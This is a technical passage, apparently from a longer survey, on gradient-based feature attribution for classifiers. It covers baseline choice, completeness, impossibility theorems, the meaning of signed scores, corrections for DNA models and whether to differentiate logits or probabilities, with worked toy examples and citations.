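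Redundancy is probably normal in time series. A heart monitor takes many readings per second, and each is nearly identical to its neighbours, so deleting one removes almost no information. Ancona and colleagues show the same effect by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares. The resulting scores concentrate on the main subject only when the squares are large.

The training data can be redundant too. Suppose "brilliant" and "superb" always appear together. One training run may produce a classifier that uses only "brilliant", and another run an equally accurate one that uses only "superb". A ranking that is faithful to each classifier has to change between the two. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this point in a computer-checked proof: when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete.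 ("Complete" describes a ranking there and has nothing to do with scores that add up.)

### Large gradients on steps that contribute little

If the toy's input changes to (1, 1, 0), the gradient is still (0, 0, −2), so x3 is the only step with a non-zero score. But x3 equals its baseline value of 0, so it contributes nothing. A contribution depends on how far the step is from the baseline as well as on the slope, which is also why the two investments in the earlier example swapped order.

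A slope can also be steep over a distance too short to matter. The graph of f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) looks like a straight line because f(x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses functions like this one to show that a gradient may give no information about how a model behaves even a short distance away.

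Another objection is that the gradient can be large for steps that have no relation to the label. For example, a chest sensor might record the heartbeat plus noise from the patient's movements, while a wrist sensor records only the movements. A good classifier subtracts the wrist signal from the chest signal, so its gradient for the wrist sensor is large, although the wrist signal alone contains no information about the heart. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes the gradient, integrated gradients and several other popular methods for giving suppressors importance.

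The classifier uses the wrist signal and would do worse without it, so a high score for that signal can be faithful to the classifier. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the wrist signal is evidence of an irregular rhythm.

### Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients

Three common methods try to score contributions or removal effects. With x for the actual input and x′ for the baseline, step i gets the following scores:

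gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x

occlusion: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

To score a word, we apply the gradient formulas to each number in its embedding and add the results. For gradient times input, this sum is the dot product from the previous section. Occlusion instead replaces the whole embedding at once.

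Ancona and colleagues point out that, with a zero baseline, each of these scores is the step's value multiplied by a slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual input. Occlusion uses the average slope as that step alone moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the steps move together from zero to their actual values.

In the toy classifier, moving all the steps together from zero takes the input through (α, α, −0.5α), with α rising from 0 to 1. The first term grows until α = 0.5, where x1 and x2 add up to 1, and is flat after that. The slope for x1 is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying by x1 = 1 gives a score of 2, and x2 gets the same. The slope for x3 is −2 throughout, so its score is −2 × −0.5 = 1.

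| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one step at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

At the zero baseline the logit is −1, so the change to explain is 4 − (−1) = 5. Only integrated gradients accounts for all of it. This property, that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, is completeness. It follows from the chain rule. If g(α) is the logit at point α on the way, then

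g′(α) = the sum over all steps of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

In practice, software averages the gradient over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a vanilla gradient. We can use completeness to check the arithmetic. With ten evenly spaced points, the toy's steps score 1.6, 1.6 and 1 if the software treats the kink at α = 0.5 as flat. The sum is 4.2 instead of 5, so ten points are too few.

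Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit. Suppose we add the toy's steps one at a time. If x1 goes first, it gets 4 and x2 gets 0, and if x2 goes first, these two scores are swapped. The toy's scores sum to 5 either way. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable steps with equal values.

Averaging over every possible order also treats such steps equally. The result is the Shapley value, which the popular method SHAP estimates. In the toy example it agrees with integrated gradients, but for the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) it gives each step 0.5, while integrated gradients gives x1 1 and x2 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

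As with "brilliant" and "superb", these contributions don't match the effect of removing an input. Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2, but deleting x1 lowers the logit by 0 or 4, depending on whether x2 is still there.

### The baseline problem

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave x1 and x2 most of the credit. Suppose the analyst instead uses the average input as the baseline, and that average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The logit there is already 3, because 0.5 + 0.5 is enough to max out the first term. The first term stays saturated along the whole path to the actual input, so the gradients for x1 and x2 are zero. Integrated gradients now gives 0, 0 and 1 for the same classifier and input. These scores are also complete, since they add up to the change in the logit from 3 to 4.

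For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They concede that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word of no importance. They tried it on a model that reads a question and predicts what type of answer it needs. The scores highlighted sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also a suspicious one, the name "charles" for a yes-or-no answer. These examples are plausible, but they don't show that the scores are faithful.

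The path to a zero embedding also passes through inputs that correspond to no words. Halfway along it, for example, every word's embedding is half its normal size. Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the gradients in such regions, yet integrated gradients averages them into the score. Occlusion avoids the path, but it still has to run the model on a text with part of it missing.

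Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores reflect the input alone. A two-way classifier that outputs probabilities can't meet this condition for both classes, because the two probabilities sum to 1. If an empty review gets a 0.5 probability of being positive, the scores for a review at 0.98 divide up only the 0.48 difference and don't account for the first 0.5.

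Time series pose a different difficulty because zero is often a meaningful value. A heart rate of zero means a stopped heart or a loose sensor. If the analyst first subtracts the average from every reading, zero means an average heart rate, but a flat line at the average is also an abnormal recording. Any reading that equals the baseline scores zero, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the two. A classifier might rely on a reading being normal at the moment when an arrhythmia would produce a spike, yet that reading would score zero if it equaled the baseline.

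An analyst can avoid relying on one arbitrary baseline by drawing many from the training data and averaging the resulting scores, a method that Sarpong and Commey list as expected gradients. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baselines. But they also depend on which data the analyst draws from, so a dataset with 9% toxic comments will give different scores from one with 50%.

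### Shifting the inputs

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the data are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network has the same weights, and they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift:

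b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where w is a unit's weights, m is the shift, and b₁ and b₂ are the old and new constants. The two networks give the same output for every image, and both are 98.3% accurate.

The raw gradient produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients also produced identical maps when the baseline was a uniform image of the darkest value in the dataset. With that same baseline, the maps differed when the team added a picture of a checkered box to every image instead of the constant.

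Gradient times input fails because, as the previous section explained, it depends on where zero is. Integrated gradients from zero has the same weakness, as the toy classifier shows. If we replace x3 with u = x3 + 1 and rewrite the last part of the formula as −2(u − 1) − 1, every input keeps the same logit. But the third value changes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the scores change from 2, 2 and 1 to 2, 2 and −1. They now add up to 3, which is the change from the new baseline's logit of 1. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking it does not reveal the problem.

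The raw gradient passed this paper's test, although many people believe the paper refutes it. The title can mislead readers because "saliency" is a common name for the raw gradient method. The method had to pass because the two networks share their weights and the shift cancels before any other computation. Passing is also weak evidence for the method, since rescaling the inputs would have changed the gradient, and the experiment doesn't test whether a gradient measures contribution.

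Defenders of integrated gradients can also reasonably answer that zero stands for white in the second encoding, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. If the baseline shifts along with the data, x − x′ stays the same and so do the scores. A baseline should therefore be specified as an actual image, text or signal, never just as "zero".

With images, a person may notice that a saliency map looks wrong. Kindermans and colleagues designed an input shift that made gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat on a picture of a digit. They warn that such failures are harder to spot in audio and language. Word embeddings are especially vulnerable because their zero point has no agreed meaning.

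### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with a good baseline, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

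The theorems assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. They apply to any rule that uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a step slightly would raise the output. The rule has one rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and another when the truth is no, each measured on the model in the class for which that rate is lowest. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

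A model with a single step shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another, g, rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75 and then falls with slope −2. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the step a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g, so you can't tell from the score alone whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

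Longer inputs don't help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if the output depends on only one step, a complete method that gives zero to irrelevant steps must assign the entire change to that step. The same pair of models therefore works in a sequence of any length.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from integrated gradients' scores. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since integrated gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients fails on a particular trained classifier, and the method may work well on one that is nearly linear.

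The vanilla gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example, it is 1 for f and −2 for g, which correctly tells the two apart. Bilodeau and colleagues find that the gradient is reliable for questions about very small changes, where integrated gradients and SHAP are not. The gradient is the simplest of the three methods, but it works better here because the question is about sensitivity.

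There is also an impossibility result for the gradient when changes to the input are larger. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, given the model's output at a point, it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other points. For linear functions the gradient is as informative as possible, because together with the output it determines the whole function. For the class of all differentiable functions it is completely uninformative, even with a cap on how steep they can be, because one can always bend a function in a tiny region around the input to produce any permitted gradient there without changing its values at the sampled points. Knowing only which input has the largest slope is equally uninformative for this class.

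The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most 10d. Then the straight-line prediction for a change of size d is off by at most 5d². If a step's slope is 2, raising the step by d raises the output by at least 2d − 5d², so the output is guaranteed to rise for any positive d below 0.4. Without such a limit there is no guarantee at any distance, and people who use a large trained network rarely know one. The theorem covers tabular data and, like the one for complete methods, considers every function a class of models allows, including ones that training might never produce.

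*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result of Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising, since nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a highly non-linear model. That is fair, but people still use one number per step for sequence classifiers, most of which are highly non-linear. The paper also shows that such scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups instead. In the toy classifier, x1 and x2 have a removal effect of 4 as a group and x3 has an effect of 1, which add up to the whole change of 5. However, the analyst has to find the right groups first, and 200 steps contain 19,900 pairs, before counting larger groups.

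Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the requirements themselves. They prove that any linear, complete method that gives zero to irrelevant inputs must equal

∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at a chosen point x₀ and ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers. With a zero baseline and x₀ = x, the main part is gradient times input. If the scores also respond smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where L measures how strongly they respond, d is the number of inputs and M is the model's greatest curvature. So for a nearly linear model, all these methods give nearly the same scores as gradient times input, and the more elaborate ones add little. The bound is loose for text, because a 200-word review in BERT has d = 153,600. The two authors would keep linearity and drop the other requirements.

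Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the toy classifier, eight runs cover every combination of deletions and show that either x1 or x2 is enough, which no list of three scores can express. A 200-word review has far too many combinations to run them all, but checking whether the verdict changes when both "brilliant" and "superb" are deleted takes only one extra run.

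## What a positive or negative score means

The third step of the toy classifier has a gradient of −2 and a value of −0.5, so its term in the logit, −2·x3, adds 1. The step therefore counted in favour of the class despite its negative gradient.

The sign of a gradient shows whether the output rises or falls as the input value increases. A contribution's sign shows whether the output is higher or lower with the step at its actual value than it would be with the step at its baseline. We calculate the contribution by multiplying the gradient by the step's difference from the baseline.

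Suppose a classifier for abnormally slow heart rhythms has a logit that falls by 0.1 for every extra beat per minute, and the baseline is 70 beats per minute. A reading of 45 contributes −0.1 × (45 − 70) = +2.5 to the logit for "slow", and a reading of 95 contributes −2.5. The gradient is −0.1 for both patients. It correctly indicates that a faster pulse would make a "slow" verdict less likely, but it doesn't show which patient has the slow heart.

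The sign of a contribution depends on the baseline. Against a baseline of 40 beats, the reading of 45 contributes −0.5, so the same slow pulse now counts against "slow". Both kinds of sign also reverse if the analyst differentiates the training error instead of the logit.

### Inputs that have no "up"

Raising one of the 768 numbers in a BERT embedding doesn't correspond to any change in the world. By contrast, a heart rate has units and a direction, so raising it by one beat per minute describes something that could happen to a patient, and a pixel can become brighter.

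The sign of a mean slope is partly arbitrary because it depends on the coordinates the embeddings happen to have. This is consistent with the signed mean's poor results on text.

What can happen to a word is that another word takes its place. If the word has embedding e and gradient g, and the replacement has embedding e*, the first-order prediction for the change in the logit is

g · (e* − e)

In the two-word classifier from earlier, the first word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −3). The predicted change in the logit from replacing it with a word at (1, 2) is 3 × (−1) + (−3) × 1 = −6. The actual change is −2, from 2.25 to 0.25, so the prediction has the right sign but is three times too large.

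The sign of a word's score depends on what the word is compared with. "Good" may support a positive verdict compared with "awful" but weaken it compared with "brilliant". The usual dot product, g · e, compares the word with an embedding of all zeros, so a positive score means roughly that the word supports the class more than a vector that represents no word.

### Four slopes for every letter of DNA

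DNA has only four letters, so we can compare each one with every possible replacement. DNA classifiers usually receive each letter in one-hot form, as four numbers for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the others. The gradient then has a slope for each of the four letters at every position, including the three that are absent.

Part of this gradient is arbitrary, as Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, pointed out. The four numbers at a position add up to 1 in every real sequence. The network never meets an input with any other total, so training doesn't constrain what it does with one. To see the consequence, take a trained classifier f and define a second one:

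f₂(x) = f(x) + c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the two classifiers always agree and we can't use data to choose between them. But all four slopes of f₂ are larger by c, which can be any number. The value of c can also differ from position to position, which looks like noise in a saliency map.

The data do constrain the differences between slopes. Replacing A with T lowers x_A by 1 and raises x_T by 1, so the predicted change is the slope for T minus the slope for A, and c cancels.

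The correction removes the part that all four letters share. Let n = (½, ½, ½, ½), the direction of length 1 in which all four numbers rise equally. The part of the gradient g along this direction is (g · n)n. Since g · n is half the sum of the slopes, each entry of (g · n)n is a quarter of the sum, which is the mean. Subtracting it gives

corrected slope = slope − mean of the four slopes at that position

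Suppose the slopes for A, C, G and T are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, and the sequence has an A at this position. Gradient times input gives the position a score of 2.1. The mean slope is also 2.1, so subtracting it leaves corrected slopes of 0, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Despite its large positive score, the A supports the class no more than the average letter does, and replacing it with a T would raise the output by about 0.3. The correction reduces the L2 norm of the four slopes from 4.22 to 0.37. An analyst who used the mean of the original slopes as the reduction would keep only the arbitrary part and discard the differences between letters.

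The correction is equivalent to using a better baseline, an even mixture of the four letters with 0.25 for each. Multiplying the slopes by the difference between the actual letter and this mixture gives the same score of 0 for the A. Subtracting the average embedding before taking the dot product could help with words in the same way, by removing the dot product's dependence on where zero lies, but the analyst would have to decide which words to average over.

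To find out how large the arbitrary part is in practice, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle α between the gradient and the plane of inputs that add up to 1:

sin α = |g · n| / ‖g‖

In the example above, the angle is 85 degrees. The team generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins bind to. They then trained each of four network designs 50 times to classify the sequences, with different random starting weights each time. In a typical saliency map, the angle was above 30 degrees at 20–40% of positions, above 45 degrees at 10–20%, and above 60 degrees at 5–15%. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar results. Larger random starting weights led to larger angles, as expected if training does not change this part of the network's behaviour.

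The correction consistently brought the scores closer to the planted motifs on three measures. One of them, cosine similarity, was almost bound to improve because the target values at each position add up to zero. The shared part of the gradient therefore can't add to the match and only adds to the gradient's length, by which the measure divides. The other two measures use only the score of the letter that is present and have no such guarantee, so their improvement is the real evidence that the correction helps.

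Majdandzic and colleagues warn that the correction removes noise from this source only. Many large angles occur at positions with low scores, where correcting them changes little. The biggest corrections occur where all four slopes have the same sign. For some of the pictures of real DNA, the team chose sequences with large angles where the correction looked convincing, so those pictures don't show its typical effect. They rarely saw a map look worse after the correction, and they recommend always applying it.

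Replacing each letter in turn and rerunning the network avoids the problem, because every input is then a real sequence. For 200 letters, this takes 600 extra runs.

### The dispute over absolute values

Many saliency maps discard the sign even where it has a clear meaning. The standard map for photographs uses absolute values, and the L1 and L2 norms can't be negative either.

The main objection to absolute values is that they hide counter-evidence. If a review calls the acting brilliant and the plot dull, a map without signs may highlight both words equally, and a reader can't tell that the verdict was positive despite "dull". Ancona and colleagues left the standard saliency map out of their comparison for this reason. They also showed that counter-evidence exists. When they blanked out the pixels with the most negative contributions in an image of a handwritten digit, the output for the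 class rose.

Getting the sign right is harder in larger networks. On Inception V3, a network for classifying photographs, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based contribution methods they tested predicted the sign poorly. A score with the wrong sign may mislead a reader more than an unsigned score.

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (*A matter of attitude*, 2023) tested the sign of the gradient itself. They split the standard map into a positive map of the pixels where more brightness would raise the class score and a negative map of those where less brightness would. They then blackened pixels in order of importance and recorded how many images kept their original classification. A lower average means that the map was better at identifying the pixels whose darkening changes the classification.

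Across six combinations of network and dataset, this average ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 for the standard map and from 0.11 to 0.37 for the positive map, which did better in every case. When pixels were painted white instead, the negative map did better in every case, with averages of 0.11 to 0.37 against 0.21 to 0.46.

The design of the test favours the signed maps. Blackening a pixel can only lower its value, and the standard map includes many pixels where a lower value raises the class score. The result shows that the sign of the slope often predicts the effect of a large change, but not that the standard map picked irrelevant pixels. A fairer test would rank the pixels by absolute slope and then move each one in the direction that lowers the class score.

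The case for dropping the sign is that positive and negative slopes often belong to the same pattern. Suppose a heart monitor's classifier looks for a sudden jump between two readings, with z = 5(x2 − x1), and the readings are 0.2 and 1. The slopes are −5 and 5, and the contributions are −1 and 5. There would be no jump without the low first reading, yet a map that shows only positive scores leaves it out. Adding the two slopes gives zero even though the readings jumped.

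The sign is also harder to interpret in photographs, because an object may be lighter or darker than its background. The sign then depends on the lighting as much as on the object. This may be why, as Llorente and colleagues report, researchers commonly use signed gradients for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but not for photographs.

In *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, Huang and Liu (2024) describe three approaches to negative gradients. The first discards them because it takes them to belong to other classes. The second lets the choice depend on the data. The third, which Huang and Liu follow, treats the size of the gradient as importance, whatever its sign. They compared positive-only, negative-only and absolute versions of five gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients but not the vanilla gradient.

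The table gives average results relative to the unmodified methods, whose results are set to 1. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a lower number is better. The insertion test adds those pixels first, and a higher number is better.

| Test and images | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, everyday objects | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Deletion, skin lesions | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
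| Deletion, places | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Insertion, everyday objects | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Insertion, skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Insertion, places | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

Positive scores did best in every deletion test and absolute scores did best in every insertion test, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The most informative result is that negative scores alone did 98% as well as the original methods at finding the pixels to insert, which is hard to explain if they are just noise or belong to other classes.

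Absolute scores also matched human outlines of the objects better on one measure, with 9% lower error, but slightly worse on another. The outlines show where a person sees the object, so comparing scores with them tests how plausible the scores are but can't establish that they are faithful.

### Three readings of a negative score

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used tasks where logic determines which inputs matter, so they did not need humans to outline them. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added inputs that did not affect the answer. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained for tests, and applied 14 scoring methods, but not the vanilla gradient.

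For each method, the researchers tried leaving negative scores as they are (so that they rank below zero), setting them to zero, and taking their absolute value. They kept whichever option failed least often, counting an example as a failure if any input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

The best reading varied. Absolute values worked best for integrated gradients and two other methods, setting negative scores to zero worked best for four, including DeepLIFT, and leaving them alone worked best for seven. This is awkward for anyone who wants a general rule, because integrated gradients and DeepLIFT usually give similar scores. (They can diverge in networks that multiply signals together, as the transformers in this study do.)

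Even with its best reading, integrated gradients failed on 26% of examples, averaged over the two classes, and the worst method failed on 53%. These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the team used the same measure to choose the readings. But a network can classify every example correctly and still let an irrelevant input change its output slightly. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that some of the apparent failures may therefore accurately reflect what the network did.

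All the methods had trouble with XOR gates. An XOR gate is true when exactly one of its inputs is positive, so a positive input supports "true" if the others are negative and opposes it if one of them is positive. The sign of an input's score can therefore describe its effect in one example at best, not in general.

### Scores that cancel in tests on time series

Signs also affect how researchers compare methods. A common test removes the highest-scoring steps all at once and measures how much the output changes. Suppose four steps contribute 5, −5, 1 and 1 to a logit that adds them up. Removing the first two leaves the logit unchanged, while removing the last two changes it by 2. The test therefore favors a method that wrongly ranks the last two highest over one that correctly ranks the first two highest.

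Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has misled research on time series. They propose removing the steps one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adding up the sizes of the changes along the way. They call the total the cumulative prediction difference, or CPD:

CPD = the sum over k from 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

Here x_k is the input after k removals, F gives the probabilities of all the classes, and the L1 norm sums the absolute changes in those probabilities. In the example, applying the same procedure to the logit gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10 for the correct ranking and 1 + 1 = 2 for the wrong one.

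They tried both tests on a network that predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will die. The table shows the same integrated gradients scores ranked in two ways, from the most positive down and by absolute value, and compares both rankings with three methods designed for time series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of points (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
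|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Keeping the signs of its scores is enough to move integrated gradients from the middle of the table to first place on the usual test, because the points it removes then all push the prediction the same way. On CPD, ranking points by the absolute value of their scores works best. Jang and colleagues also found that methods that learn a mask over the input tended to score points that counted against the prediction as zero, so removing these supposedly unimportant points still changed the output.

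CPD can mislead too. Suppose four readings contribute 4, 4, −4 and −4 to a logit of 0, so the probability is 0.5. Removing both positive readings and then both negative ones moves the probability by a total of 1.00. Removing the same readings in alternating order, positive then negative, moves it by 1.93, although their absolute scores are all equal. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and ask users not to order the readings by sign to inflate it.

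CPD also doesn't measure whether a method got the signs right, since it uses only absolute scores and absolute changes. Testing the signs requires removing supporting and opposing steps separately, and checking that the output falls without the supporting steps and rises without the opposing ones.

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, ran the second half of this test. TimeSliver is a network whose last stage is linear, so its logit is a weighted sum of terms that each come from a known stretch of the series. It gives every time point two scores by adding up the supporting and opposing terms separately. The team removed the 2% of points with the strongest opposing scores and checked whether the logit for the predicted class rose.

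On brain recordings from sleeping people, removing the points that TimeSliver identified as opposing raised the logit by 0.26 on average. The logit rose by 0.16 with integrated gradients, the next best method, and fell by 0.11 when the team removed random points. With TimeSliver, it fell by 0.07 on a set of animal sounds and rose by only 0.02 on engine recordings. The team concludes that most of the animal and engine recordings contain no opposing points. That may be true, but the results would look the same if such points existed and none of the 12 methods could find them.

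The gain on the sleep data is also uncertain, since its standard deviation is 0.22. The team computed each method's scores from one network, then tested them on that network and three others and averaged the results. The test therefore partly measures whether a point opposes the class for networks in general, not only whether the scores are faithful to the network they came from.

Pandey and colleagues also tested the effect of letting opposing terms cancel within a single time point. Keeping separate totals gave an accuracy score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, on each of two artificial datasets with known relevant points. Letting the terms cancel lowered these scores to 0.75 and 0.70, but made no difference on two other datasets. Replacing the separate totals with absolute values reduced accuracy by 13%.

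The same cancellation can occur in text whenever a step is longer than a word. If a sentence praises the acting and criticizes the plot, its signed word scores may sum to nearly zero, as they would if the classifier ignored the sentence. Reporting separate positive and negative totals for each sentence would distinguish the two cases.

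## Which output to differentiate and how to normalise the scores

Most of the gradients so far have been of a logit. An analyst can also differentiate the probability or the loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier with one output, this choice changes the size of the scores and sometimes their sign, but not which step has the largest score in magnitude. For a classifier with a logit for every class, it can also change which step has the largest score.

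### One output

Let z be the logit and p its probability. If the positive class is the correct label, the usual loss is L = −log p. The chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

In the toy classifier, z is 4 and p is 0.982, so the factor is 0.0177 for the probability and −0.0180 for the loss. The third step's slope of −2 becomes −0.035 for the probability and +0.036 for the loss. Each factor is the same for every step, so the order of the magnitudes doesn't change. The signs reverse for the loss because raising the logit lowers the loss.

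Both factors shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. If a larger constant raised the toy's logit from 4 to 8, the third step's slope would still be −2, but the gradient of the probability would be −0.00067, 53 times smaller than before. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that loss gradients on confident examples are close enough to zero for random noise from training to dominate them.

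The loss also depends on which label counts as correct. With the negative class as the label, the loss is −log(1 − p) and the factor multiplying the logit's gradient is +p, so the toy's −2 becomes −1.96. Denil and colleagues reversed the predicted label, which has the side benefit of making the loss gradient almost equal to the logit's gradient when the prediction is confident.

The choice between logit and probability affects integrated gradients more, because p(1 − p) changes along the path from the baseline. The toy's three steps get 40%, 40% and 20% of the total for the logit, and 44%, 44% and 13% for the probability.

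### Several outputs

With several classes, each probability depends on all the logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the gradient for class c:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − the sum over all classes j of p_j · ∂z_j/∂x)

The bracket is the slope of one logit minus the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of the loss is minus the bracket, so the loss and the probability still rank steps in the same order, but the logit on its own may rank them differently.

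The coding-agent monitor from the first section has made-up logits of 1 for "continue", 0 for "deliver" and 2 for "abort". We assume that all three logits have a slope of 5 with respect to step A, and that their slopes with respect to step B are −1, 0 and 1 respectively.

| Output | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| "Abort" logit | 5 | 1 |
| "Abort" probability | 0 | 0.39 |
| Loss, with "abort" as the label | 0 | −0.58 |
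| "Abort" logit minus "continue" logit | 0 | 2 |

Differentiating the logit gives step A five times the score of step B. But a small change in step A has no effect on any of the probabilities, so it can't affect the verdict.

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that this problem has no limit. Let f₁, …, f_C be the logits of a classifier with C classes, and add the same function g of the input to each of them. The new probability of class i is

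e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g · e^(fᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

which is the old probability. The two classifiers agree on every input, and the training loss can't distinguish them. But the gradient of every logit has changed from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything. Setting g to 1,000 times the value of the fifth time point would make that time point look decisive for every class in almost any classifier. The same freedom affects occlusion and integrated gradients when they use a single logit.

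The arbitrary part of a DNA gradient had a similar cause, and subtraction removes this one too. In the difference between two logits,

(fᵢ + g) − (fⱼ + g) = fᵢ − fⱼ

so g cancels. The difference also equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ), which means that the probabilities determine it completely.

A binary classifier with a single output, such as the toy classifier, avoids the problem for the same reason. Its logit is log(p/(1 − p)), so adding anything to it would change the probability. But many two-way text classifiers have one logit for each class, and the analyst has to subtract one from the other, as Arras and colleagues did in their test of singular and plural verbs.

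With more than two classes, the analyst must choose what to subtract from the logit of class c. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which explains image classifiers, considers the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and their log-sum-exp, log Σ e^(zⱼ). Adding g to every logit raises each of these by g, so subtracting any of them removes g. Subtracting the log-sum-exp gives log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), the log-odds of class c against all the others. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of the probability divided by p_c(1 − p_c), so it ranks steps in the same order as the probability's gradient but doesn't shrink just because the classifier is confident. In the example, it gives step A 0 and step B 1.73. The log-odds is probably the best default, unless the question is about one particular alternative, such as why the monitor chose "abort" over "continue".

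### What experiments show about the choice

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the classifier is confident. Their evidence is mostly mathematical.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a paper that favours differentiating the class probability because the resulting scores contrast the chosen class with its rivals. The review points out that the paper measures success by the class probability in all its results, which gives an advantage to scores obtained by differentiating that probability.

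A test with planted answers gave the opposite result. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to assign any picture containing a planted pattern to a chosen class. They measured how much of the pattern the top-scoring pixels covered. Gradient-based methods covered more of it with the logit than with the probability. On a second measure, whether restoring the top-scoring pixels stopped the misclassification, the better choice varied between datasets. Contrastive outputs did worse than the logit for these methods.

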